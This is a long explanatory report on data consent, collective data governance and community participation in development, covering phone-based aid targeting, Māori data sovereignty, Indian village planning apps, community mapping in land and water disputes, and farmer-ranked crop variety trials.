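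Togo's emergency cash programme used phone records without subscribers' informed consent, according to Mussgnug and Leonelli in *A critical framing of data for development*. They also warn of "function creep", the use of a system for something beyond its original purpose. Statistics that identify poor subscribers could help a lender or a political party find them, and a household that agreed to be considered for a grant has not agreed to that use.

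### What the law gives a farmer

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. Companies must offer notices in English and 22 Indian languages, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. However, most of these duties start only in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

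The Act also lets state bodies process personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, certificate or licence without asking again, if the person has agreed to such use before or the data are already in an officially listed government database. That could cover much of what AgriStack does. The rights to see, correct and erase data apply to data that a person consented to share, so they may not help a farmer whose entry came from the land records. The regulator can fine a company that breaks the rules, but the money goes to the state.

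Most African countries now have a data law too, and some give farmers more rights. Under Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, a farmer can withdraw consent at any time and claim compensation for damage. If a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects her, she can ask for a new decision that involves a person. To use that right, she has to know that a computer made the decision. The African Union's data convention came into force in 2023, when 15 of the Union's 55 members had ratified it, and it binds only those that have.

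These laws mostly protect information about identifiable people, so they may not cover a village's average yield or the acidity of its soil. South Africa's law is unusual because it also protects companies and other legal persons. A registered farmers' cooperative therefore has data rights of its own there, but an unregistered village does not.

### Harms to people who never signed

Suppose a man leads a mapping team to a grove where his village holds its rites. He understands the project and signs the consent form. Once the coordinates are online, loggers and treasure hunters can find the grove. His own consent was valid, but he shares the grove with the rest of the village.

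A village poverty score can harm people who refused to take part in the survey, because aid may go elsewhere if the model rates their village as fairly well off. In Cox's Bazar, each household in the consumption survey helped set the rule for about 20 others.

Kukutai (2024) argues in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that individual data rights offer limited protection when companies can draw conclusions about whole groups. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports a stronger Māori view, that information about a family or tribe is collective by nature and no individual can own it.

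The best-developed form of group consent is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). "Free" means that nobody coerces or manipulates the community. "Prior" means that the community has time to discuss the project before work starts or officials issue permits. "Informed" means that it gets the relevant facts in a language and form it can use. The community then decides through its own institutions, and may say no. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) asks states to seek such consent before they take certain actions, including approving projects that affect Indigenous land. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and it does not mention datasets.

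Something close to this happened in India. In 2013 the Supreme Court left a dispute over a bauxite mine in Odisha's Niyamgiri hills, which the Dongria Kondh people hold sacred, largely to village assemblies. All 12 assemblies rejected the mine. A similar vote on a map of sacred sites would be much cheaper to organise than a vote on a mine, but it would have to be held before the map was published, because coordinates can't be withdrawn once others have copied them.

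The main standard for data is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, have the power to govern them, and be able to hold users to account, and their wellbeing should come first at every stage. CARE complements the older FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A scientist following FAIR alone might put the grove in a searchable public database, but under CARE she would first have to ask the people who worship there whether it should appear on a map at all.

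Communities have some practical tools for setting terms for how their data are used. Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* is a model contract from New Zealand in which Māori communities set the terms for maps and other data about their culture. Kukutai describes digital labels that communities attach to records in public collections to state where the material came from and how others may use it. The labels have no legal force, but they help institutions that want to behave well.

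Group consent has difficulties too. Somebody has to speak for the group, and where a few families dominate the village assembly, the speaker will probably come from one of those families. Two villages may also share one grove, and one of the labels exists for such cases. A vote also shouldn't replace individual consent, because an assembly with a good claim to decide about the grove has a very poor claim to hand over a woman's phone records.

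FPIC and CARE were also written for Indigenous peoples, so a village of non-Indigenous smallholders in Bihar cannot claim the same rights, even though a bad score can cause the same harm there.

### Data under collective control

Te Hiku Media, the New Zealand organisation behind the Māori speech recordings, has probably gone furthest in putting these ideas into practice. Tribes in the far north set it up as a radio broadcaster more than 30 years ago. Its software licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which the holder of something valuable looks after it for others.

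Anyone who wants to use Te Hiku's speech tools must sign a binding agreement. According to Kukutai, it forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and using the tools to build collections of Māori text or speech. Te Hiku decides who gets access, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) says that requests from Indigenous communities and those who support their languages come first. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send recordings through the tools remain the guardians of those recordings.

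Users of Rongo, Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app, agree to different terms. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of what they share and may use it to improve its models. That purpose is nearly as broad as the ministry's "to improve agricultural services", but users know who holds their recordings, and the organisation answers to five local tribes.

That accountability affects the technical work. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of words the speech recogniser got wrong had fallen from 27% to 10% over several versions. A new version then lowered the error rate further but began to misspell words with "wh", which many native speakers in the region pronounce as "h", so that *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*. The language specialists held the release back. An organisation that looked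 only at the error rate would have released the new version, even though it was worse for its own community. The team suspected that 930 hours of extra English audio had caused the fault, and fixed it partly by adding about 90 hours of speech with more regional variety.

Jones, Mahelona and colleagues (2025), in *Kaitiaki*, argue that open data can harm Indigenous peoples. The reason, according to the licence, is that most of them lack the resources to benefit from open data. The paper acknowledges that two New Zealand government funds paid for the work, so public money has supported Māori control of the data. A future government could withdraw that funding.

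Other villages would struggle to copy this. Māori are about 17% of New Zealand's population, and the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi and later settlements give their tribes political and economic influence. But New Zealand's privacy law recognises no collective right to privacy, so Te Hiku relies on contracts, which bind only those who sign them. Its supporters continue to build their own infrastructure. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a new Māori-run storage network that operates independently of government sites.

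Abalobi, a South African non-profit, works with people whose livelihoods are closer to those of smallholders. Its app, which grew out of work between University of Cape Town researchers, fishers and fisheries officials, lets small-scale fishers log their catches, costs and earnings. Each fisher decides who else may see the log, and a linked marketplace helps to sell the fish to restaurants. Grants have paid for much of this, alongside income from the marketplace. Because control rests mainly with individual fishers, Abalobi is a weaker example of collective governance than Te Hiku. But fishers can use their logs immediately, even if researchers never do.

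*From Community Network to Community Data* (Fendji, 2025) proposes combining a data pool, or shared store, with a data cooperative, whose members jointly own and govern the data, for villages with few digital records. The scheme would build on community networks, the small internet services that some villages run for themselves. The network's cooperative board, with data experts added, would decide who may contribute and how to settle disputes. The data would sit on the network's existing servers, and contributors might get free internet vouchers. The scheme would start with a pilot.

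This would keep costs low, but a voucher may be hard to turn down if the village network is the only connection for miles, which is the lack of alternatives Heeks describes. Fendji also wants the data to be open, a policy that Te Hiku's staff reject. Openness seems fine for a list of local school materials, but if a record of medicinal plants were open, a drug company could take the knowledge and owe the village nothing. A board could decide this for each dataset, provided it had the power to keep some of them closed.

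### Extraction or neglect

Critics call it "data extraction" when data are collected in poor places and the value goes elsewhere. In *Data Rich*, the journalist Karen Hao (2026) objects to calling poorer countries "data rich" because she thinks it invites companies to treat people's data like minerals. She quotes Te Hiku's leaders, who say that outsiders took Māori land and are now taking Māori data and "trying to sell it back to us as a service". Mussgnug and Leonelli add that opening up farm data can mostly benefit multinational agribusinesses, because they can afford to analyse the data and turn them into products.

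A related charge is "ethics dumping," in which companies and researchers try out risky systems in poorer countries, where the people affected have less protection. It doesn't fit the Bangladesh study well, since an American and a Bangladeshi ethics committee both reviewed the plan. It fits Togo better, if subscribers there really had no chance to refuse. The lockdown left the government little time, but people signed up for the payments by phone, so the registration menu could easily have included a consent question. An emergency might justify asking only a short question, but it wouldn't justify keeping the records for other uses.

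Leaving people out of the data also harms them. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, and the statistics office had to add people from other government records. During the pandemic, by contrast, tribes used a Māori-run data platform to see vaccination rates by neighbourhood and decide where to send their outreach teams. Fendji argues that many rural areas face the more basic problem that nobody has recorded their circumstances digitally.

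The same household can face both dangers. Mussgnug and Leonelli point out that communities which resist data collection may lose aid. In the Bangladesh simulations, the 6% of households that refused consent, gave no phone number or had no matching records were ranked last for aid. That is a heavy penalty for refusing, and the programme could have avoided it at little cost. Visiting all of these households, about 6,400 out of 106,000, with the proxy means test at $1.25 each would have cost about $8,000 plus some training, out of a budget of $5 million. The proxy means test and the phone-based method both estimate consumption, so the programme could have put everyone in one ranking, and a household could have kept its phone records private without giving up its chance of a grant.

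## What changes when villagers help decide what is mapped?

Villagers can't keep their village out of a satellite image, because satellites photograph all the land they pass over, whereas a household in Cox's Bazar could keep its phone records out of the model if it gave something up. Villagers can still have a say in what people add to the map made from the image, and in what the map is for.

Commons Connect, an Android app for planning wells, ponds and other works in Indian villages, is a well-documented attempt to give villagers a say in what is mapped. The CommonsTech Foundation, a non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, builds it as part of CoRE Stack, a collection of open maps and software launched in 2023. Local charities take the app to villages. When the foundation designed it, the main source of money for such works was the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural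 Employment Guarantee Act (MGNREGA), a 2005 law that promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Labourers on the scheme dug the ponds, and a council's choice of where to put a pond determined who would have water.

### One pond, recorded twice

Data scientists first run machine-learning models on satellite images and environmental data to produce map layers showing surface water, crops and tree cover, and how each has changed over the years. Nearly all the AI is used in this step.

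A landscape steward then takes the layers to the village on a phone. Stewards are usually young people from the area, trained by a local charity. They hold meetings in each settlement, where villagers go through the wells, ponds and fields on the map and add what is missing. The steward records who owns each well or pond, who can use it and whether it needs repair, along with the households' caste, livelihood and income. The method comes from participatory rural appraisal, but uses a phone instead of sticks and coloured powder.

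Next, the villagers discuss what they lack and agree on a list of works, which the project calls demands. The app turns the list into a Detailed Project Report. The village assembly considers the report, which then goes to the panchayat, the elected council for a group of villages, for scrutiny and approval.

The table shows what each kind of record would contribute in a hypothetical village of 40 households with one pond. CoRE Stack (2026), which reports on a workshop with its partner organisations, lists many of the same indicators for deciding which ponds to restore.

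| Question | Satellite layers | People at the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the pond? | Its position and the area of its water surface | It lies beside the landowners' settlement, 2 km from the Dalit one |
| How long does it hold water? | Until March ten years ago, until December now | The same |
| Why does it dry up sooner? | Rainfall has fallen slightly | Silt has blocked the inlet channel for three years |
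| Who owns it? | No information | One family, which dug it on its own land |
| Who benefits? | Winter crops on the fields around it | Six households, none of them Dalit |

A council that had only the map layers might reasonably pay labourers to deepen the pond. The villagers' answers suggest that clearing the inlet would be cheaper, that either job would mostly help six households, and that the Dalit settlement needs a water source of its own.

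At the workshop, people who plan works asked for data by village or panchayat instead of by microwatershed, a small area that drains to a single point, because villages and panchayats are the units officials use for planning. But village and panchayat data both hide a gap between two settlements in the same village, and that gap is the main problem in this example.

Villagers fill in the app's forms but did not write them. CoRE Stack's *Front page coverage in Dainik Bhaskar* summarises a Hindi newspaper's report on how PRADAN, a large Indian development charity, uses the app in the state of Jharkhand. A village plan that used to take two weeks now takes three or four days, partly because the forms capture "all important fields and nothing more". The forms' designers decided which fields were important. The foundation changed the forms in November 2025, so they can be revised, though a villager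 would probably have to go through a steward or a charity to get a field added.

The caste field also uses the government's groupings: Scheduled Castes (the official term for Dalit castes), Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Although these categories come from outside the village, they are useful because officials find it harder to dismiss a village that describes its wells in the state's own terms. The household is a cruder unit, since a record that a well serves 12 households leaves out who walks to it and how far.

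### Fieldwork in four states

*Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* (Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino, 2026), a University of Manchester study, examines the app's pilots. It reverses Heeks's earlier framework, which explained why people join digital systems on bad terms, to look for what might produce good terms. Ganapathy visited sites in Gujarat in April 2025, and in Rajasthan, Jharkhand and Odisha that November. The 58 participants were 7 foundation staff, 8 charity staff, 18 stewards and 25 other villagers. She held 11 interviews and 7 focus groups, observed work in the field and read project documents.

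The staff said they began with a problem, before anyone had an app in mind. One charity worker recalled finding that MGNREGA money was spread very unevenly among the villages within a panchayat, and asking why. Part of the answer was that some village assemblies never met and others were dominated by a few powerful families. The team therefore wanted a record of who had which wells and who had asked for what, so that villagers could hold the council to account. Starting from this problem is much better than starting from a ministry's twenty years of maize statistics. Still, the people who framed the problem worked for the foundation and its partner charities, and they described their reasoning after the fact.

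The meeting places also changed. A charity worker in Odisha described a ward in three or four parts, one half a kilometre from the centre and another 2.5 km away. Families from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes often lived in the farther parts and did not come to meetings. With the app, stewards went from settlement to settlement and could compare what each group had. One steward gave the example that Scheduled Caste and Tribe families had two wells and Other Backward Classes had ten.

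A charity could hold meetings in outlying settlements without any satellite data, and the researchers accept that the AI's role may be "more incremental than transformative". In a blog post about the fieldwork, Ganapathy writes that she kept looking for the AI and did not find it. Villagers asked her whether the tool could strengthen their claims and make the council answer for its decisions, not how the algorithm worked.

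The software helps by leaving a record. A spoken request at an assembly is easy to forget, especially when the person making it is poor. After early pilots, CoRE Stack (2025) described people holding up their printed demands and saying, "Now we can follow up."

Stewards and staff also said that when the map didn't match conditions on the ground, the villagers' word prevailed. A steward in Jharkhand estimated the error at 10 to 20%. Charity staff trained stewards to doubt the app and test it on site, and one worker in Odisha said that a technical objection was not a valid reason to reject a demand, because need mattered more. This reverses the usual practice, in which a farmer has to prove that the database is wrong.

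However, the study relies on accounts from people who apply this rule, and does not follow a disputed pond through to a decision. The rule also works best when villagers agree. If a landowner says anyone may use his well and his labourers say they may not, the steward has to choose what to enter. Separate meetings at least make it more likely that the steward hears both answers.

### Who can use the report?

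The app first appeared in English and later in Hindi, Gujarati and Kannada. In November 2025 the project reports were still only in English, although these are the documents that go to the assembly and that villagers would need to challenge the council. Anyone who cannot read English has to trust the steward's summary. This is probably the easiest of the project's weaknesses to fix, and later versions may have done so.

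Villagers' dependence on the stewards and the staff who support them is a harder problem. A charity worker told Ganapathy that stewards easily understood a list of falling rainfall figures but not a graph, so staff had to simplify much of the data. Most villagers could not use the app on their own. Ganapathy and colleagues warn that communities could end up mainly supplying data, with little ability to act on it.

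Stewards also need an income. At the December 2025 workshop, charities said that the work often weakens once the organisation that started it leaves, and that irregular pay drives stewards away. Some had seen the government hire field workers they had trained. A government job would give a steward a regular wage, but it would also make her an employee of the state whose spending she helps villagers question.

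The foundation has built a chatbot that lets villagers send in demands directly. It might reach women and lower-caste families who say little in assemblies. Workshop participants worried about how to weigh one person's request against the village's shared priorities, and about the extra work for stewards, who have to review the messages. They agreed to pilot the chatbot and let each charity decide whether to use it to collect demands or only to give out information.

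The study acknowledges that the poorest villagers have little voice in it. The 25 villagers spoke only in focus groups that included stewards and charity staff. The charities had arranged the visits, and in Odisha their staff translated. A woman who thought her steward had left out her family's well would have found it awkward to say so there. The stewards speak for the community in much of the paper, but they tend to be better educated and better connected than their neighbours.

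### From an approved demand to a finished pond

Ganapathy and colleagues do not claim that the app has made villages more equal, which would require wells, ponds and money to shift towards the people who had least. The available figures cover only demands and approvals. In July 2025 CoRE Stack reported that 20 villages in Uttar Pradesh, Jharkhand and Odisha had submitted over 180 demands, of which 100 had been approved. By December SUPPORT, a charity in Jharkhand, had presented 30 project reports to village assemblies, which led to the approval of more than 230 additional demands. The two figures may overlap because SUPPORT also took part in the earlier pilots.

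Both count approvals, but a lack of money and labour can delay construction of an approved pond for a long time. Neither shows whose demands succeeded. If most of the 80 or so demands without approval in July came from outlying settlements, the pilots would have repeated the old pattern despite better documentation. CoRE Stack also asked which demands get "filtered out, and why". It is well placed to find out, since the app records the caste of the households that use each well. The app's makers have also added a way to track budgets and construction after approval.

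In March 2026 the foundation introduced software that could change which demands get through. CoRE Stack calls it a demand validator, and it checks each proposed structure against rules about slope, catchment area, streams and land cover. There is a good case for these checks, since another speaker at the December workshop described recharge pits and farm ponds that had failed because they were in the wrong place.

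But such a check can easily become a veto, which the charity worker in Odisha wanted to avoid. The workshop discussed planting fruit trees among crops, which works best on large farms with plenty of rain but would most benefit small farmers in dry places. Participants therefore proposed separating whether the trees will grow (suitability) from who needs them (relevance), and letting each organisation adjust the thresholds. A validator that checks slope and streams tests only suitability. If a demand fails that test, the villagers could reasonably ask for the nearest site that passes, so that their need stays on the list.

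### The money now comes with a map

In December 2025 India's Parliament passed a replacement for the law that paid for most of these works. The new law, known as VB-G RAM G, took effect on 1 July 2026. The Pioneer's *MGNREGA replaced by VB-G RAM G* (2026) reports that the new law raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of work per household and sets a minimum wage of 300 rupees a day.

The scheme's funding has changed more. MGNREGA was meant to grow with the demand for work. Under the new law, the central government gives each state a set allocation, and the state pays for anything beyond it (Nair, 2026, *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework*). States also have to cover about 40% of the cost (The News Minute, *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*). Sangeetha (2026, *VB G RAM G*) reports that the states' combined bill is set to rise fourfold, to 353 billion rupees, and that a few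 states face increases of 5 to 24 times.

When a panchayat has a fixed sum to spend on a village's list of demands, a pond for one settlement takes the place of a pond for another unless the state adds money, which poor states will find hardest to do. A record of who already has water is more useful when there is less to share, but better-off families also have more reason to fight over the record.

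The government now also wants villages to plan with maps. Its new framework replaces what it calls "wish list" planning with plans made on government platforms, including a mapping portal called Yuktdhara. In May 2026 PRADAN showed other charities how to feed Commons Connect plans into Yuktdhara, and CoRE Stack hopes Commons Connect can become communities' planning tool for the scheme across the country. According to *Centre unveils VB-GRAMG planning framework* (Nitnaware, 2026), the village assembly keeps its power to approve the plan.

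However, the assembly now decides within limits that officials have set. The framework lists 107 permitted works, 32 of them for repair and maintenance. It also sets the share of spending that goes to water, based on the block's official groundwater class. The share is at least 65% where groundwater is over-exploited or critical, around 40% where it is semi-critical and 30% where it is safe.

These shares have a sound purpose, since a village that pumps its aquifer dry harms its neighbours too. But the class is a measure of how much groundwater there is, and it reveals little about who can reach it. The village with the invented pond could lie in a "safe" block while its Dalit families walk 2 km for water. In a critical block, a settlement that most wants a path to the clinic would have to compete for the remaining 35% of the money. Villagers who map their own needs can point out such problems,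 but only the government can change the shares.

### When the software proposes first

Another tool for the same jobs scheme changes the order of the steps, so that the villager picks a site before the software suggests what to build. *How rural communities are rewriting the story of AI* (2026), from the International Institute for Environment and Development, a London-based research organisation, describes CRISP-M, an app the institute developed in Madhya Pradesh. It combines rainfall, soil moisture and vegetation data with ten map layers and works offline. A villager stands in a field, drops a pin on the map and gets a list of structures that would suit the spot, such as a trench or a low earth bank. She can accept, change or reject the proposal. Trained local volunteers, called climate saathis ("friends"), help people use the app.

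IIED tested early versions of the app in 18 village councils over nine months. Villagers said which maps confused them and which indicators helped, and they influenced the icons, the language, the offline mode and the use of photographs to check finished works. Government scientific agencies supplied data and helped check it, and the drought warnings use thresholds aligned with national guidance. The villagers' influence was therefore strongest on the interface, as in most of the academic projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Villagers could reject individual proposals, but IIED does not describe them changing how the app decides what to propose.

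Showing people a proposal first probably affects what they ask for. A farmer who sees "trench" on the screen is likely to discuss trenches, much as villagers in older aid projects learned to request whatever the visitors could supply. In Commons Connect, villagers discuss their needs before suitability is checked, which makes it easier to raise needs that the rules don't cover.

IIED's account is most convincing in its small, specific cases. Rukmani Bai, 55, farms land that is not in her name, so she has often been unable to claim help meant for small farmers. She told IIED that people in meetings began to treat her with respect once she brought information from the app. Suresh, a farmer who had thought village assemblies were a waste of time, used the maps to show how runoff crossed his field and got approval for a bank to hold back the water. Dinesh Kumar and others photographed damaged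 structures that had gone without repair for years.

IIED also says that early warnings reduced emergency borrowing and helped families avoid leaving for work. It gives no figures for either effect, and it is describing its own tool. The rural development ministry adopted CRISP-M for MGNREGA planning in several states, but that was before the new law took effect. IIED lists a public budget tied to the plans as one of three conditions the approach needs to work.

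### Maps made for a dispute

In all the cases above, villagers were asking a government for a share of its money. Other communities want data because they are in conflict with a government, so different facts are worth collecting.

*How data can strengthen community stewardship of the commons* (India Development Review, 2026) gives an example from Kalahandi district in Odisha. In 2012 India introduced digital mapping to help villages claim rights over the forests they had customarily used. Officials were supposed to help each village assembly map its boundary, but they often used the technology to reduce the area. Villagers in Kalahandi responded by walking their full boundaries with GPS devices to collect coordinates they could compare with the official ones. The article reports that this allowed them to challenge inaccuracies, but not how much forest they gained.

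The Yaqui people of Sonora, in northern Mexico, have long been in dispute over water. A 1940 presidential decree granted them up to half the water stored by a dam on their river, and in the past two decades they have fought an aqueduct that carries river water to the state capital. *Rethinking AI tools for climate action through frugal and community-centered design*, by Albornoz and Johnson, describes a dashboard that the Yaqui community of Vícam made with Diversa, an AI and data organisation in Quito, and Técnicas Rudas, a Mexican group. According to Diversa's team, the question came from the community, which wanted to understand its access to water, the state of the river and how the authorities governed it.

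The partners then held workshops and surveys with leaders, women and children, which shaped what the dashboard measured. It contains environmental data and an archive of Mexican water law for use in assemblies and court cases. The Yaqui can use rainfall and river levels to show that they are short of water, but they need the law to show that somebody owes them more. A team that started from a dataset would probably not have thought of including the archive.

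In the Mau Forest of western Kenya, the Ogiek have faced repeated evictions in the name of conservation. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in their favour in 2017 and in 2022 ordered Kenya to pay reparations. The community can share its concerns about climate justice through Voice of the Ogiek Messenger, an AI-powered messaging system. The dispute was the Ogiek's own, but the idea of a messaging system seems to have come from the researchers, one of whom recalled the team asking, "How about we found a messaging system".

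The Ogiek's main power was to say no. The team took the idea to the Council of Elders and treated refusal or a change of direction as legitimate answers. The elders discussed whether the project could harm their court cases, since a government's lawyers could quote a careless message, and whether the researchers would take more than they gave. Work began only after they approved. The elders were free to refuse because the community did not depend on the system for anything then, unlike a farmer who needs a Farmer ID to buy fertiliser.

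The results of both projects are unclear, and the sources are better evidence of how the work began. Albornoz and Johnson do not say who maintains the Yaqui dashboard or the Ogiek system today, and they report no court case, policy or eviction that either has affected. They interviewed organisations that build such tools, so the quoted accounts of listening and consent are the builders' own.

Albornoz and Johnson describe IARAA, a Brazilian chatbot about ecological farming and land reform. The Landless Workers' Movement, a mass organisation of rural workers, developed it with two allied groups. It uses open-source language models but draws its answers only from a library that the groups assembled. The groups therefore decide which farming knowledge the chatbot uses, a choice that agronomists and institutes made for most of the chatbots in Kenya and Bihar. Small farmers who disagree with the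 movement's politics would presumably find some answers missing.

The clearest example of an official category changing comes from Ernakulam, a coastal district of Kerala in southern India, where high tides flood people's homes. Women from Kudumbashree, the state's network of women's groups, often led the recording of when and where the water came in. EQUINOCT, an organisation that makes flood models, combined such local records with scientific modelling in a forecasting website. In January 2025 village representatives and district officials met to review the evidence and agree on priorities. A year later, Kerala declared high-tide flooding a state-specific disaster.

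IDR credits the declaration to this sustained effort, although lobbying and bad floods may have helped too. Indian states may spend part of their disaster relief funds on disasters they have declared themselves, so the new category can make relief money available. Officials still have to decide how high the water must rise, or how many days it must stay, before a household counts as a victim. The women's records of when and where the water came would be a good starting point for that decision.

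## Can farmers' own judgements serve as the data?

The women in Ernakulam recorded where and when the tide came in, which anyone standing in the same doorway could have checked. Some plant breeders ask farmers for opinions, which are harder to check. They hand out seed, ask which variety did best, and use the answers to decide what to recommend or release.

Breeders usually compare new varieties at a few research stations, where staff fertilise and weed every plot the same way. This method has a poor record on small farms. A village field may be colder, drier or poorer in nitrogen, so the variety that does best at the station can do badly there. Farmers also choose seed for reasons that stations rarely measure, such as how the grain cooks.

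### Three unnamed bags

The best-known method is tricot, short for "triadic comparison of technology options". Its developers work at what is now the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, part of the CGIAR network. They first called it "crowdsourced crop improvement", but dropped that name because they thought calling farmers a crowd was disrespectful. In *The tricot approach* (2024), de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues report about 150,000 plots so far, planted with cereals, vegetables, beans and root crops.

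Suppose the younger of the two sisters joins a trial of 12 bean varieties on 150 farms, which is about the size the developers advise. ClimMob, the free online platform that supports these trials, assigns her three varieties at random, while keeping the number of farms growing each variety roughly equal. A field agent brings her three small bags of seed marked A, B and C. She plants each variety in a separate plot on her land and looks after them as she would any beans.

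She also gets a booklet with a pair of drawings for each trait, such as a vigorous plant and a weak one, so that people who can't read can take part. For each trait she picks the best and worst of the three varieties, and the remaining one ranks second. She learns the names of the varieties only at the end, so a famous name can't influence her choices. In most trials she keeps the harvest.

No farmer has to compare more than three things, so the method avoids the tiredness that made the wealth rankings in Indonesia less accurate. In Rwanda it also cost 27% less than a conventional on-farm trial, after the researchers allowed for the difference in statistical power. A single farmer's ranking is not very reliable, but a comparison with breeders' scores in Honduras found that the rankings were valid once there were enough of them.

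### From partial rankings to scores

No farmer in this trial has grown more than three of the 12 varieties, so nobody can rank them all. Researchers combine the partial rankings with the Plackett–Luce model. It gives each variety a positive number called its worth, and treats a ranking as two choices. The farmer picks the best of the three, then the better of the two that remain. If the worths are a, b and c, the chance that she ranks them in the order A, B, C is

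P(A, B, C) = a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c)

If A, B and C have worths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the order A, B, C has a chance of 0.5/1.0 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.30, and the reverse order has a chance of 0.2/1.0 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.075. About one farmer in 13 should therefore give even the least likely order, and under the model her ranking is not an error.

In a real trial, researchers know the rankings and need to estimate the worths. A computer searches for the worths that make all the observed rankings, taken together, most probable. This works even for varieties that nobody grew side by side. If some farmers compare A with B and others compare B with D, A and D can be compared through B.

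The model assumes that the third variety doesn't affect how the other two compare. In the example, A beats B with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, however good or bad the third variety is. A ranking also doesn't record amounts, so a farmer whose three varieties all failed gives the same kind of answer as one whose varieties all did well. Trials often include a familiar variety for this reason.

Averaging can also mislead. Suppose A fetches the best price but tastes the worst, and half the farmers grow beans to sell and half to eat. The model could give A a middling worth, though no farmer rates it that way. Researchers can estimate separate worths for the two groups, but only if somebody recorded why each farmer grows beans.

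### Do the rankings hold on other farms?

van Etten, de Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Crop variety management for climate adaptation supported by citizen science*, used 12,409 farmer-managed plots of beans in Nicaragua, durum wheat in Ethiopia and bread wheat in India. They split the farms by climate and looked for points at which the order of the varieties changed. In Nicaragua it changed when the warmest nights passed 18.7°C, close to the 20°C at which beans are known to suffer from heat. Nobody had asked the farmers about temperature, so their rankings were picking up something real about the plants.

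The rankings differed from official advice. Nicaragua's national catalogue recommended two bean varieties for the area, and both did worse than the beans farmers already grew. Two heat-tolerant varieties that the catalogue recommended only for warmer areas did better than the two recommended for the area. In India, a wheat variety released in 1996 did better than one from 2011 that the national wheat institute was promoting.

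The likely gain for any one farmer was modest. Van Etten and colleagues estimated that their recommended variety would beat the best officially recommended one 58 to 60% of the time in Nicaragua, 59 to 65% in Ethiopia and 51 to 62% in India. At 60%, four farmers in ten would still prefer the officially recommended variety. Over a run of average seasons in Nicaragua, the beans farmers already had did slightly better than every new variety.

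This comparison also uses farmers' rankings both to make the recommendations and to judge them. An official list chosen only for yield could do worse because farmers were judging something else. A fairer test needs grain weights, which de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues (2021) collected for *Data-driven decentralized breeding increases prediction accuracy in a challenging crop production environment*.

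Researchers first grew 400 kinds of durum wheat at two Ethiopian research stations and used the results and the plants' DNA to predict how varieties would do on farms. Then 1,165 farmers each grew and ranked four varieties, three drawn at random from a smaller set and one commercial. Technicians weighed the grain. The researchers predicted each season's farm results from the other seasons' farm data and compared these predictions with those from the stations.

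The table gives Kendall's tau, a kind of rank correlation. The percentages are tau converted into the share of pairs of varieties ranked in the right order.

| Source of the prediction | Farmers' overall ranking | Weighed yield |
|---|---|---|
| Research stations | 0.141 (57% of pairs) | 0.046 (52% of pairs) |
| Other seasons' farm trials | 0.251 (63% of pairs) | 0.109 (55% of pairs) |

Predictions from farm data were roughly twice as accurate as those from station data, and were still more accurate when the researchers used only 5% of the farm data. But the accuracy of the station data was low to begin with. For yield, predictions from station data were correct for 52 pairs in 100 and those from farm data for 55, compared with 50 by chance. In the season with the most farms, the two methods did equally well. The paper's estimate that the best wheat varieties would yield about 20% more is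 a projection over 15 past seasons, not a measured harvest.

Technicians did the weighing, so the yield column is better evidence for testing seed on farms than for farmers' judgement. The stations provide better evidence for that judgement. There, 30 men and 30 women scored the plots from 1 to 5 while the wheat was in flower, and their scores predicted yield, on the stations and on farms, better than the stations' own yield figures did. *Genomics-driven breeding for local adaptation of durum wheat* reports the same result from 10,400 plots in three Ethiopian locations. Experienced growers probably notice things about a standing crop that affect the harvest elsewhere, such as how well it copes with cold.

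Farmers can also rank varieties by yield about as well as measurement does. *Estimating on-farm genotypic performance and variability using ranking data* (Dorado-Betancourt, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2026) compared farmers' yield rankings with measured yields in four African trials of groundnut, maize and sweetpotato. The two methods almost entirely agreed on which varieties were genetically better, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.997. In both maize trials the farmers also measured the yields, so the agreement there is weaker evidence.

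Rankings don't record how much varieties differ, so a trial that uses them needs about 30% more plots of each variety to be as precise as one that uses measurements. Dorado-Betancourt and colleagues also found that the Plackett–Luce model tends to exaggerate the gaps between varieties when the underlying trait follows a bell curve, though it still puts the varieties in the right order. They conclude that rankings are most useful for traits that can't be measured directly, such as flavour.

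### Taste, firewood and price

Farmers can rank flavour only if someone asks about it. In the Nicaraguan bean trial, researchers asked farmers to rank the beans overall and on eight traits. The traits, as listed in *gosset*, a paper on software for analysing rankings, were vigour, plant shape, resistance to pests, resistance to disease, drought tolerance, yield, marketability and taste. Marketability reflects price, but the researchers did not ask separately about cooking time.

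The overall ranking partly makes up for this. If the younger sister prefers B because it needs less firewood, she can mark it best overall and B's worth will rise. But the breeder won't learn why she prefers it, so he can't breed for lower firewood use. If B also yields less than A, he may think she answered carelessly.

Asking farmers to choose the traits beforehand works better. In *Farmer participatory evaluation of Amaranthus cruentus L. breeding lines*, which reports on trials of a leafy vegetable, men and women agreed with the researchers on six traits before scoring anything, including dark green leaves and the ability to give several harvests.

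Some trials also ask people to judge the cooked food. Shoppers in Cameroon and Nigeria ranked samples of eba, a dough made from cassava flour, and the researchers matched the rankings with laboratory measurements. Those in Cameroon preferred brighter eba that held together well, while those in Nigeria liked it harder and springier.

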